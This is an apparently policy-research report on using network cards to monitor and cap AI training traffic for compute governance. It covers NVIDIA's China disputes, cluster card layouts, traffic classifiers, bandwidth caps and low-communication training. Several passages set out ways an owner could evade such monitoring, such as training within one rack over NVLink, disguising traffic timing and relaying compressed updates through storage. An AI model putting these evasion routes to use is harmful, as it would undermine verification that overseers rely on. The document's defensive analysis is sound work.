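For network cards, the most relevant Chinese case is about competition law. In 2020, NVIDIA bought Mellanox, the Israeli company that created the BlueField and ConnectX cards, for about $7 billion. China's market regulator approved the purchase on seven conditions and kept two of them secret, according to *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). The public conditions require NVIDIA to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible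 with competitors' products, as CFi.CN's *英伟达为获收购批准承诺关键技术不移美国* (2026) explains.

China opened an antitrust investigation of NVIDIA in December 2024. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken the conditions (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). The announcement came during trade talks with the United States in Madrid, so it may have been partly a bargaining move. NVIDIA links the dispute to US export controls, which obliged it to sell weaker products in China. The regulator had not published a final decision by 3 December 2026.

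This case concerns supply. NVIDIA is publicly accused of failing to meet its obligations to Chinese customers, not of putting a backdoor in a card. But the case supports the third kind of distrust better than the H20 dispute supports the first two, because US rules did limit what NVIDIA could sell.

If a card vendor can have undisclosed obligations to one government, other governments have reason to hesitate before relying on its keys. On 2 December 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said NVIDIA's general counsel had disclosed a promise to Beijing not to move certain critical technology to the United States. Moolenaar did not identify the technology or say whether the promise still applies, and NVIDIA declined to comment.

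Western governments have themselves objected to hardware that outsiders might control, in the case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Australia barred Huawei from 5G mobile networks in 2018. In 2020 Britain ordered its operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Neither government published proof of a deliberate backdoor.

Years of inspection had not kept the British market open to Huawei. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre under official oversight examined the company's equipment and source code. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious engineering defects and said it could give only limited assurance about the risks. British officials did not attribute the defects to the Chinese state. They made the 2020 decision because new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products still harder to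 assess.

Huawei is a closer precedent for network cards than the H20 in one way, because its equipment carries other people's data. But a mobile network serves the public and may carry emergency calls, while a card in a training cluster serves one company, which could in principle isolate it from the internet.

### Do buyers avoid distrusted hardware?

After the H20 summons, Chinese authorities put pressure on buyers. In August 2025, they sent companies notices discouraging use of the chip, especially for government or security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September, the cyberspace regulator told Alibaba and others to stop testing another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) adds that several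 companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of these chips. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

These companies apparently wanted the chips until the regulator intervened. The same was probably true of many customers of Micron, the American memory chip maker. In May 2023, Micron failed a Chinese security review that took less than two months. Operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products, and Geopolitechs reports that other companies also became very cautious. Official distrust can clearly reduce sales, but it is much less certain whether buyers would have reacted to the security risk without an official signal.

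Evidence also suggests that demand in China continues. Faisal reports that NVIDIA has stopped selling licensed H200 chips there but still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China, so those buyers evidently want the hardware more than they fear it.

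A buyer could replace a network card more easily than a GPU. Cards connect to servers through PCIe and, on Ethernet, to each other through common standards, so a company can often keep its GPUs and change the card. AWS, for example, uses NVIDIA's GPUs with its own Nitro cards. Chinese companies have similar options. Alibaba introduced its own card for cloud servers, the CIPU, in 2022, and start-ups such as Yusur sell DPUs. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built around 384 Huawei AI chips, connects to the rest of the data centre through Huawei's own cards.

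This makes the commercial objection stronger for cards than for GPUs, but the existence of these products doesn't show that companies built them out of distrust. Alibaba's card came out three years before the H20 summons, and Amazon built Nitro without any comparable fear of a foreign government. Large cloud companies want their own cards so they can control cost, performance and security.

A regulator could prevent buyers from substituting another card by making the governance card a condition of buying the GPU. Buyers would then choose between whole systems, and if they distrusted the card, the vendor could lose the much larger sale.

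### Four replies to the objection

Supporters of hardware governance reply that the critics' objections apply to bad designs. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts the Clipper chip with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which ensures that a device runs only legitimate system software. Customers value the Enclave. CNAS concludes that good mechanisms do not need secret monitoring or backdoors.

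The comparison is limited because the Secure Enclave protects customers from thieves and malicious software, while a governance card would protect an outsider from the customer. CNAS also describes chips that slow down or stop when their licence runs out. Even if such a mechanism is completely open, the licence issuer can still stop a customer's work by refusing to renew the licence.

Four more specific replies deal with different parts of the problem.

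| Reply | Surveillance | Remote shutdown | Foreign supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary attestation | The owner decides what to disclose | Adds no power to stop work | No help |
| Open design | Buyers can look for hidden reporting | Buyers can look for hidden commands, but a declared one remains | Other countries could make the card |
| Metering without disablement | The concern remains | Removes the power, if updates cannot restore it | No help |
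| Approval by several parties | One party cannot widen the reporting alone | One party cannot order a shutdown alone | A party might refuse to approve updates |

Voluntary attestation is the easiest option for owners to accept, but an owner who intends to cheat can easily decline it. It would be most useful to companies that gain something from showing compliance, such as access to better chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for wider export controls. But a voluntary tool can become compulsory. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for customers, and a year later some of them had to use it.

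Open designs would let both sides search for hidden functions, and a country worried about its supply could manufacture the card itself. But the verifier would then have to trust a card made under the other side's control. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, which is why Petrie and Aarne want inspectors to compare random samples.

Metering without a shutdown function best addresses NVIDIA's stated objection, but it would not have satisfied the Chinese regulator, which objected to tracking as well as shutdown. A promise that a card only measures is also weak if the vendor can add blocking in a firmware update. The hardware would have to make blocking impossible, as a passive tap does, or the owner would need a veto over updates. Private logs could ease the fear of surveillance by hiding workload details from the verifier.

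Requiring several parties to sign a command would protect an owner from one hostile government or one stolen key, but not from a bug that let an intruder bypass the signature check. The requirement could also cause a dispute if one party refused to sign an urgent repair.

None of these replies would necessarily change a government's decision to favour domestic suppliers. Before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security had already advised people in sensitive posts to use domestic chips and operating systems. Making a foreign card more trustworthy removes one reason to exclude it, but a government that wants to build up its own industry still has others.

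### What buyers' orders could show

Total sales to China are poor evidence of what Chinese companies think of the hardware, because export bans, official guidance and industrial policy also affect sales. If Congress bans Blackwell-class sales, for example, orders will be lost whatever those companies think. Buyers' choices are better evidence in countries where American and Chinese systems are both on sale and the government lets buyers decide.

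The Fleet Intelligence requirement offers a partial test for GPUs because it applies to neoclouds outside the United States but not to American ones. Researchers could compare the two groups' orders before and after November 2026, and check whether the foreign companies that left NVIDIA bought systems without location checks. They would have to account for new US rules on remote access to GPUs, which NVIDIA began applying at the same time. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the rules particularly concern Malaysia and Singapore.

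The clearest evidence about cards would come from a vendor that sold the same server with either an ordinary card or a governance card. If buyers chose the ordinary card at equal price and speed, the discount needed to change their minds would measure their distrust. Selling one governance card that only meters traffic and another that can also block it would separate the fear of surveillance from the fear of shutdown. A third version, made to the same design by a manufacturer in the buyer's own country, would show how much of the resistance was about foreign supply.

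## Which AI clusters have these cards and which traffic they see

In many of today's AI clusters, a rule requiring a DPU in every server would cover none of the traffic between GPUs. The DPU is normally on the front-end network, which handles storage, management and outside traffic, while other cards connect the GPUs.

### NVIDIA's designs from Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA publishes reference designs for its SuperPOD clusters that specify the cards in each server. These designs are good evidence of what NVIDIA recommends but weaker evidence of what buyers install, because the largest clouds replace some of the parts.

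The H100 design in NVIDIA (2023) lists no DPU. Eight ConnectX-7 cards connect the GPUs, and two more handle storage and management. A DPU rule would have no effect in a cluster built this way until the owner installed DPUs.

In the GB200 rack design described in NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, each of the 18 compute trays has four ConnectX-7 cards for the GPU network and two BlueField-3 DPUs for storage and management. The DPUs provide 400 of the tray's 2,000 gigabits per second of network capacity, but they carry none of the traffic between GPUs in different racks. NVIDIA's and Cisco's designs for the later GB300 racks also pair BlueField-3 DPUs with separate ConnectX cards, and Cisco's design can scale to 73,728 GPUs.

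This layout makes it easy to overestimate what DPUs cover. An owner could truthfully report a DPU in every server even if all the GPU traffic between racks went through ConnectX cards that the DPUs don't control. Product descriptions can also mislead. Cisco advertises a firewall for BlueField DPUs that helps block "east–west attacks". That firewall can stop an intruder from moving between servers on the front-end network, but it doesn't filter traffic on the GPU network.

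The BlueField name also doesn't indicate whether a card can act as a checkpoint. In a cluster design from Supermicro, which builds AI servers, eight BlueField-3 SuperNICs connect the GPUs and a BlueField-3 DPU handles storage. The SuperNICs ship in NIC mode, with their cores inactive, so the only working checkpoint is on the storage side. Sales and adoption figures for DPUs are therefore little help in estimating coverage unless they separate cards that connect GPUs from cards that handle storage.

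In Vera Rubin systems with Astra, the DPU sets the rules for the GPU network as well. A full rack has 144 ConnectX-9 cards and 18 BlueField-4 DPUs, according to NVIDIA, so each DPU would control eight ConnectX-9 cards.

Not every server with a BlueField-4 has this arrangement, however. In NVIDIA's 2026 design for the smaller Rubin NVL8 server, the DPU handles only storage and management traffic. A regulator who wanted to reach the GPU network would therefore have to require control over the cards on that network, not just specify a model of DPU.

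### The clouds' own cards

AWS has the clearest coverage, because its Nitro cards also handle the traffic between GPU servers. *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* confirms that this includes AWS's machines with Blackwell GPUs. According to a 2019 talk published by the OpenFabrics Alliance, the Elastic Fabric Adapter's transport protocol runs on the Nitro chip itself. The adapter can also read and write GPU memory directly, according to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*. A rule about DPUs would therefore cover all the traffic between these servers if it defined DPUs to include Nitro cards.

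In its machines with H200 and later NVIDIA GPUs, Google Cloud uses ConnectX cards for GPU traffic and its own Titanium cards for storage, management and internet access. A Vera Rubin machine with four GPUs has ten network cards, of which eight are ConnectX-9 and two are Titanium. It apparently has no BlueField-4, and therefore doesn't have NVIDIA's version of Astra.

The Titanium name, like BlueField, can mislead. Mehta and Kim (2025), in *Google Cloud at GTC*, describe a "Titanium ML network adapter" for GPU traffic, which Google builds on the ConnectX-7. This adapter is separate from the Titanium card on the front end.

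Google doesn't say whether its front-end Titanium cards control the ConnectX cards. Customers who rent its GB200 machines get a virtual slice of each ConnectX card, and the physical port counters they can read don't change as traffic flows. Customers who rent the newer GB300 and Rubin machines get the physical device, with working counters. They may therefore have more influence over the card, unless Google has locked its settings from elsewhere, so whether Titanium controls the card matters more on these machines.

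Microsoft says its GB300 machines give each GPU 800 gigabits per second of InfiniBand bandwidth. In the 4,608-GPU cluster Microsoft built for OpenAI, that connection runs through NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNICs. Microsoft also puts its Azure Boost hardware in these servers. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports from a Microsoft keynote that the company uses DPUs between GPUs and storage. None of this shows that a Microsoft card controls the ConnectX-8s.

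It is less clear which network cards Microsoft uses in Fairwater, its newer data centre design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a single flat network for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Converge Digest adds that the network is two-level Ethernet, but neither identifies the card.

Oracle puts storage, management and customers' data on one interface of its Acceleron SmartNIC. Its description covers its cloud servers in general and doesn't identify the card on the GPU network, so it is unclear whether the interface also carries GPU traffic.

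The table summarises the evidence. Its fourth column covers only traffic that crosses the GPU network, and leaves out NVLink and similar links.

| Cluster | Storage or front-end card | GPU-network card | Share of GPU-network traffic a DPU rule would reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SuperPOD | ConnectX-7 | ConnectX-7 | None | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA GB200 SuperPOD | BlueField-3 | ConnectX-7 | None | NVIDIA |
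| GB300 rack designs | BlueField-3 | ConnectX-8 | None | NVIDIA, Cisco |
| Supermicro Ethernet design | BlueField-3 DPU | BlueField-3 SuperNIC | None while the SuperNICs' cores are inactive | Supermicro |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL8 SuperPOD | BlueField-4 | ConnectX-9 | None | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | BlueField-4 | ConnectX-9 | All with Astra, none without it | NVIDIA |
| AWS, Blackwell GPUs | Nitro | Nitro | All, if Nitro counts as a DPU | AWS |
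| Google, H200 to Rubin GPUs | Titanium | ConnectX-7, 8 or 9 | Unknown, depends on who controls the ConnectX cards | Google Cloud |
| Microsoft, GB300 GPUs | Azure Boost | ConnectX-8 | Unknown, for the same reason | Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| Microsoft Fairwater | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Converge Digest |
| Oracle | Acceleron SmartNIC | Unknown | Unknown | Oracle |
| Meta, xAI, large Chinese clouds | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

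The blanks for Meta, xAI and the Chinese clouds aren't evidence of secrecy, since these companies may have described some of their clusters publicly.

### A training run inside one rack

Even a card on every GPU-network link would miss the NVLink traffic inside a rack. For a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, AWS gives 130 terabytes per second over NVLink, counting both directions, and 28.8 terabits (3.6 terabytes) per second through the network adapters, counting only one. NVLink therefore has about 18 times the network's capacity in each direction. For a Vera Rubin rack, the ratio is about 9 to 1, based on the 260 terabytes per second that NVIDIA reports for NVLink.

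These figures are capacities, and the actual traffic depends on how engineers divide the job. If the job fits in one rack, the GPU network may carry no traffic.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters by a common method takes about 8 terabytes of memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. The GPUs in a single Vera Rubin rack have 20.7 terabytes. NVIDIA lists the rack's peak speed for training with 8-bit numbers as 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, it performs about 4.4 × 10²² operations a day and reaches 10²⁵ in about 230 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. With 4-bit numbers, the rack could in principle reach that threshold in half the time.

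The owner could leave the GPU-network cards unplugged throughout. Google Cloud says that customers who use only one group of 72 GPUs can omit the GPU network, because NVLink connects all 72.

The front-end card would carry the training data, but there isn't much of it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this run would use about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 13 terabytes at four bytes each. Over 230 days, that averages less than 0.7 megabytes per second, on a card that can carry 100,000 megabytes per second. The owner could also copy all the data onto the rack's own drives before training starts. In Google's version, the drives that serve four of the GPUs hold about 51 terabytes.

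A single rack would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow for the largest models. To finish sooner, a company would have to use several racks, and the updates that keep them synchronized would have to cross the GPU network. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin SuperPOD, for example, joins 14 racks with 1,008 GPUs in total. How much the blind spot matters therefore depends on how many chips the scale-up network can join.

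### How large these groups have become

The number of chips connected this way varies widely between manufacturers. AWS connects up to 64 of its Trainium2 chips. NVIDIA's current racks join 72 GPUs, and its planned ones will join 576. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 chips. Google connects up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips, the training version of its AI chip, in one pod (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

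A TPU 8t can perform 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers. If it runs at half that speed with 8-bit numbers, and the pod again sustains 40% of its peak, one pod would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days. All traffic between its chips could stay on Google's dedicated links. In that case, rules about network cards would not cover that traffic, though the cards would still carry data entering or leaving the pod.

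Google also builds clusters much larger than a pod. Its Virgo network can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi say a single training cluster can exceed one million. Traffic between pods leaves the dedicated links and passes through network cards, but Gupta and Mugazambi don't say which card model Google uses.

In very large training runs, some training traffic also reaches the front-end network. Google's front-end network, Jupiter, connects storage and general-purpose servers but also links separate sites for these runs (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*). An enforcement point on that network could therefore cover part of a run spread over several sites, but in a single-site cluster it would see mainly data loading and saved copies of the model.

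### What operators would have to disclose

Three facts about each type of machine would settle most of the unknown entries: which card is on each GPU-network port, which processor can change that card's rules and firmware, and how many accelerators can exchange data without using the card. For its recent NVIDIA machines, Google Cloud's documentation already gives the card and the number of accelerators, but not which processor can change the card's rules and firmware. That information would show whether a rule about DPUs could affect those machines' GPU traffic.

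Microsoft would need to provide the same missing fact for its GB300 machines and name the cards in Fairwater. Oracle would first have to identify the card on its GPU network. Companies could disclose all of this without revealing anything about their models. An inspector could check part of it on site by comparing the declared cards with the signed identities that recent ConnectX and BlueField cards can provide.

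## What training traffic reveals and whether limiting it stops training

A card on every GPU-network port would give a verifier a record of packets. To work out from that record what the GPUs were doing, the verifier would need some knowledge of why they exchange data.

### The traffic of one training step

In data parallelism, a common way to spread training over many servers, several copies of a model process different text. At each step, every copy calculates a gradient, which has one number for each parameter, showing how to adjust that parameter. The copies then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, so they stay identical.

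Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each gradient value takes 2 bytes, so the gradients total 140 gigabytes. If each server holds one copy of the model, split evenly over its eight GPUs, each GPU has 17.5 gigabytes of gradients. Each GPU has to average its gradients with those on the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in other servers.

Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. In one widely used version, the GPUs form a ring. With four servers, it works like this:

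1. Each GPU divides its 17.5 gigabytes into four blocks of about 4.4 gigabytes.
2. In each of three rounds, every GPU sends one block to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own values. Each GPU then holds the finished total for one block.
3. In three more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished blocks around until each has all four.

Each GPU has now sent six blocks, or about 26 gigabytes. With N servers, it sends 2(N − 1)/N times its 17.5 gigabytes, which approaches 35 gigabytes as N grows. Sending 35 gigabytes at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second takes 0.7 seconds.

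The same model can produce different amounts of traffic. Some switches add up the gradients themselves, which roughly halves what each card sends. If engineers also spread the weights over all the servers to save memory, each GPU usually must collect them twice per step, and the total rises to about 52 gigabytes. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which presents a training method that communicates less, cautions that traffic on the physical links depends on the software framework and the all-reduce method.

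### What the card's records would show

A card could report how many bytes it sent, when, and to which peers, without reading the contents. In the example, a verifier could count the training steps from the regular bursts. The list of peers would show which GPUs hold the same part of the model, and therefore how many copies are training. The byte count would give a rough model size, but only if the verifier knew which communication method the GPUs used. A verifier who wrongly assumed that the 52 gigabytes came from an ordinary ring all-reduce would estimate 105 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

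A verifier also can't calculate the number of arithmetic operations from the number of bytes sent. At six operations per parameter for each token, a training step on 4 million tokens takes 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and a step on 16 million takes 6.7 × 10¹⁸. Each GPU sends 35 gigabytes in both cases, because the gradient has one value per parameter regardless of the number of tokens. A verifier could calculate an upper limit on operations from the number of GPUs, their peak speed and the running time, but that requires an inventory of the cluster more than a record of its traffic.

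The verifier needs the unencrypted payload to tell whether a block contains gradients, weights, intermediate results or text. Baker and colleagues propose logging random samples of the payload and checking that they match the code the owner declared. They warn that a tap at the server's edge gives less visibility than one at the chip.

Encryption would hide the payload from anyone outside the card, but not its size and timing. *FLARE* (2025) describes an attack that uses these features of encrypted wireless traffic to tell which of two kinds of neural network a device is training. The devices were sending updates to a central server through a wireless access point, so this is only weak evidence about what a verifier could learn in a data centre.

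### A working traffic classifier

Better evidence comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. It describes a system that finds slow training jobs on a cloud platform whose customers don't disclose what they are running. The system uses the start time, duration, size and endpoints of each data flow, which switches copy to a separate server. A network card could record the same information.

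The software first groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. Next, it divides each GPU pair's traffic into training steps by looking for changes in the gaps between flows. It then uses flow size to distinguish data parallelism from pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU handles some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. Pipeline flows between two GPUs are all the same size within a step, while data-parallel flows vary. Finally, it corrects isolated mistakes by applying the rule that if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group.

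The system identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic on 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the teams running the jobs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every pair correctly, up from 96% before the final correction. In a separate job of the same size, its reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

These results show that a verifier could learn a lot about the structure of an honest training run without reading payloads. But Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the system could tell training from inference (running a finished model), and nobody in the experiments was trying to hide anything. An owner could send dummy data between two jobs to make them look like one, or vary the timing of the steps.

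### Inference can also fill the network

Researchers have long discussed using traffic to tell training from inference. Shavit (2023) wrote in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training. The difference is very large when a model fits in one server, because inference then only has to move text in and out of the server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that communication patterns, measured at the chips or at network switches, could help identify frontier training.

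Larger models can break this rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. With expert parallelism, the experts are on different GPUs, often in different servers. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, uses eight experts per token in each, and represents a token as 7,168 numbers. If all the chosen experts are in other servers, and each number takes 1 byte on the way out and 2 on the way back, one token causes about 10 megabytes of traffic. A GPU generating 1,000 tokens per second for users would then send about 10 gigabytes per second. The GPUs in the training example would average only 3.5 gigabytes per second if each step took 10 seconds.

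Operators also often use one group of servers to process prompts and another to generate answers. The first group has to send the second its cached context, the intermediate results for every token in the prompt. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a typical attention design, the cached context is about 330 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

Traffic volume alone therefore can't distinguish training from inference, though traffic patterns might. Gradients travel between the same peers in similar amounts at every step, while cached context flows one way whenever a prompt arrives. But training a mixture-of-experts model also produces expert traffic, and reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and updating the model. Ansari warns that training and inference may become too similar for classifiers to separate. A verifier could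 cross-check the traffic against GPU telemetry or power draw. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) test these kinds of signals against disguised training.

### The case for a bandwidth cap

A cap on traffic would avoid the need to classify it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements it compared.

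*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed case. It adapts the fixed set, which has fast links inside a pod and slow ones outside, to pods of 128 GPUs. The limit would be in the network equipment instead of the chips, so it could work with existing GPUs. Inspectors could check the equipment and cables in person and through cameras, without access to the owner's code or data.

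The table shows their estimates for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on a pod of H100 GPUs.

| Traffic | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients at every training step | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Gradients with 100 times fewer exchanges and 100-fold compression | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed cap | 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second |
| Text entering the pod for inference | 85 kilobytes per second |

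Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart expect better training methods to need much less, so they assume the combined 10,000-fold reduction in the second row. They then set the cap low enough to make even this more efficient training about 100 times slower, while leaving just enough bandwidth for inference.

The cap would also restrict pipeline parallelism between pods. In the paper's example, it would allow 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, whereas Llama's training processed about 2.6 million per second.

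### Drawbacks of the cap

At 1 megabit per second, loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An owner could also use that window to exchange updates. At Llama's pace of 6.2 seconds per step, the copies would train separately for about 28,000 steps between windows, far longer than in any of the experiments discussed below.

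The cap might also block legitimate services that produce images or video. Each pod might need a metal enclosure to stop hidden radio links. The limits would need regular revision as training methods improved, and a government that left the agreement could remove them quickly.

A harder problem is that AI companies increasingly use models to generate training data. Generating text is inference, which the cap permits. If most of the computing in a future training run went into generating data, the cap would slow only the rest.

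### Permitted peers and cluster size

A card could instead restrict which machines its server may contact. This suits training because the GPUs in a training job communicate with a stable set of peers. But a list of peers doesn't limit how much data they exchange. Even if admission to the list is controlled cryptographically, a compromised member could pass data to a forbidden machine.

A limit on cluster size has a similar weakness, because separate clusters could exchange occasional updates through ordinary storage. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that was openly trained this way over the internet. Each participant uploaded its updates to cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there. A card's list of peers would have shown a storage service and none of the other participants.

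### Training with less communication

Covenant-72B builds on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare their copies with the last shared version, average the changes and continue from the result. If the groups in the 70-billion-parameter example synchronised every 500 steps, each GPU would still send 35 gigabytes at each synchronisation, but the average would fall to 0.07 gigabytes per step.

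Compression reduces this further. For Covenant-72B, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each. The table applies this compression to the example, assuming 10-second steps.

| Method | Sent by each GPU per synchronisation | Average per step | Average rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 35 GB | 35 GB | 28 gigabits per second |
| Every 30 steps | 35 GB | 1.2 GB | 0.9 gigabits per second |
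| Every 500 steps | 35 GB | 0.07 GB | 56 megabits per second |
| Every 30 steps, with Covenant-72B's compression | 0.24 GB | 0.008 GB | 6 megabits per second |

A loose cap, such as the proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second on traffic leaving a pod, would not stop these methods. Even without compression, a pod with one copy of the model would need only about 0.93 gigabytes per second to synchronise every 30 steps.

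Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 megabit per second is 8,000 times lower and would still be a serious obstacle. At that speed, a compressed update for the whole model, about 1.9 gigabytes, would take more than four hours to send. To keep the GPUs busy while each update is sent, the owner would have to train for about 1,500 steps between updates or compress the updates much more. Scher and Thiergart also assumed a 10,000-fold saving, which is more than Covenant-72B achieved. Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146 times, which corresponds to a baseline of 4-byte values. Compared with 2-byte gradients, the compression is 73 times, or about 2,200 times after including the 30-step interval between updates.

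### How much quality the model loses

The cap's effect therefore depends on how well a model learns when its copies rarely synchronise. Experiments with long intervals between exchanges have mostly used small models. In the original DiLoCo work, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart cite a later test with 1.1 billion parameters in which 125 steps reduced performance slightly and 500 steps reduced it more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that an interval of 1,000 steps made little difference at 160 million parameters but gave noticeably worse results at 600 million and 1.5 billion.

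This could mean that larger models tolerate long intervals less well, which would make the cap more effective. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes the opposite from other experiments, so the effect of model size is unsettled.

Much larger models have trained well with short intervals between exchanges. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided Google's chips into eight groups that exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps. This needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for one trained in the ordinary way.

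Google's main aim was to keep training running when chips fail. If companies adopt such methods for reliability, legitimate training will also produce less traffic, so a verifier will find it harder to treat low traffic as a sign of inference.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as many tokens in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links, but it does show that a useful model can be trained over them.

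The number of groups also affects how well the model trains. The GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 would form about 128 of Scher and Thiergart's pods. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 groups with a 178-million-parameter model that synchronised every 30 steps. All the low-communication methods got worse as the number of groups grew. With 128 groups, the paper's own method had a loss (prediction error) 0.195, or 5.8%, lower than DiLoCo's. This implies a loss of roughly 3.4 for DiLoCo and 3.2 for the new method, compared with 2.88 for ordinary training. Google's results with eight large groups are therefore weak evidence that 128 small pods would work equally well.

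Methods are still improving. *AutoLoCo* adjusts how often the copies synchronise. In a fine-tuning test with eight groups, it reached a training loss of 0.876, compared with 0.874 for ordinary training. But fine-tuning is easier than training a model from scratch.

### Why experts disagree about caps

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists bandwidth caps as an option but says that low-communication training undermines their purpose. Rahman thinks the caps would probably be ineffective. In his simulations, an owner could spread a large training run over many small sites with ordinary internet connections, though this would cost more than using one data centre. He recommends tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers instead.

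Rahman's conclusions and those of Scher and Thiergart, all writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conflict less than they appear to because they consider different cases. Rahman considers an owner who hides unregistered hardware and can buy a faster internet connection. Scher and Thiergart's cap applies around GPUs that inspectors already monitor, and it allows less bandwidth than any connection Rahman simulated. A card could help enforce that cap in a declared data centre, but it would do nothing about a site inspectors don't know about.

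Rahman's simulations also extrapolate far beyond the available evidence. Their main assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, but the simulations use up to 250 times as many copies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also says it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with frontier training.

### An experiment to measure the slowdown

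Researchers could settle much of this by measuring how much longer a capped cluster takes to reach the same loss as an uncapped one. They would train the same model on the same data in 8, 32 and 128 groups, with caps of 1 gigabyte, 10 megabytes and 125 kilobytes per second for each group. At each cap, a separate team would look for the best training method, as an owner trying to evade the cap would. Repeating the test on models with 1, 10 and 70 billion parameters would show whether the slowdown grows or shrinks with model size.

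Most of this testing wouldn't require special hardware. The loss depends on what the groups exchange and how often, so researchers could follow the same schedule on an ordinary cluster and calculate the delay a cap would add. They could then check the calculation with a smaller test on cards that enforce the cap. That test should also run permitted inference, including long prompts and images, to measure how much the cap slows an honest owner's work.

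The strictest cap would be a strong deterrent if it still made training 100 times slower at 70 billion parameters. But if a good team could reduce the slowdown to a factor of three, a four-month training run would take a year, which a determined government might accept.

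## Whether cards can measure traffic at 400 and 800 gigabits per second

A monitoring card has to handle the fastest links in a cluster without slowing them. How hard that is depends on what the verifier needs the card to do. Counting packets and bytes is easiest, filtering packets by address is harder, and encrypting them is harder still. Hashing every payload is hardest. It would let a verifier check later that the data an owner hands over matches what crossed the link. Current cards have fixed circuits for counting, filtering and encryption, but no published test shows a DPU hashing all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link.

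### How many packets a link carries

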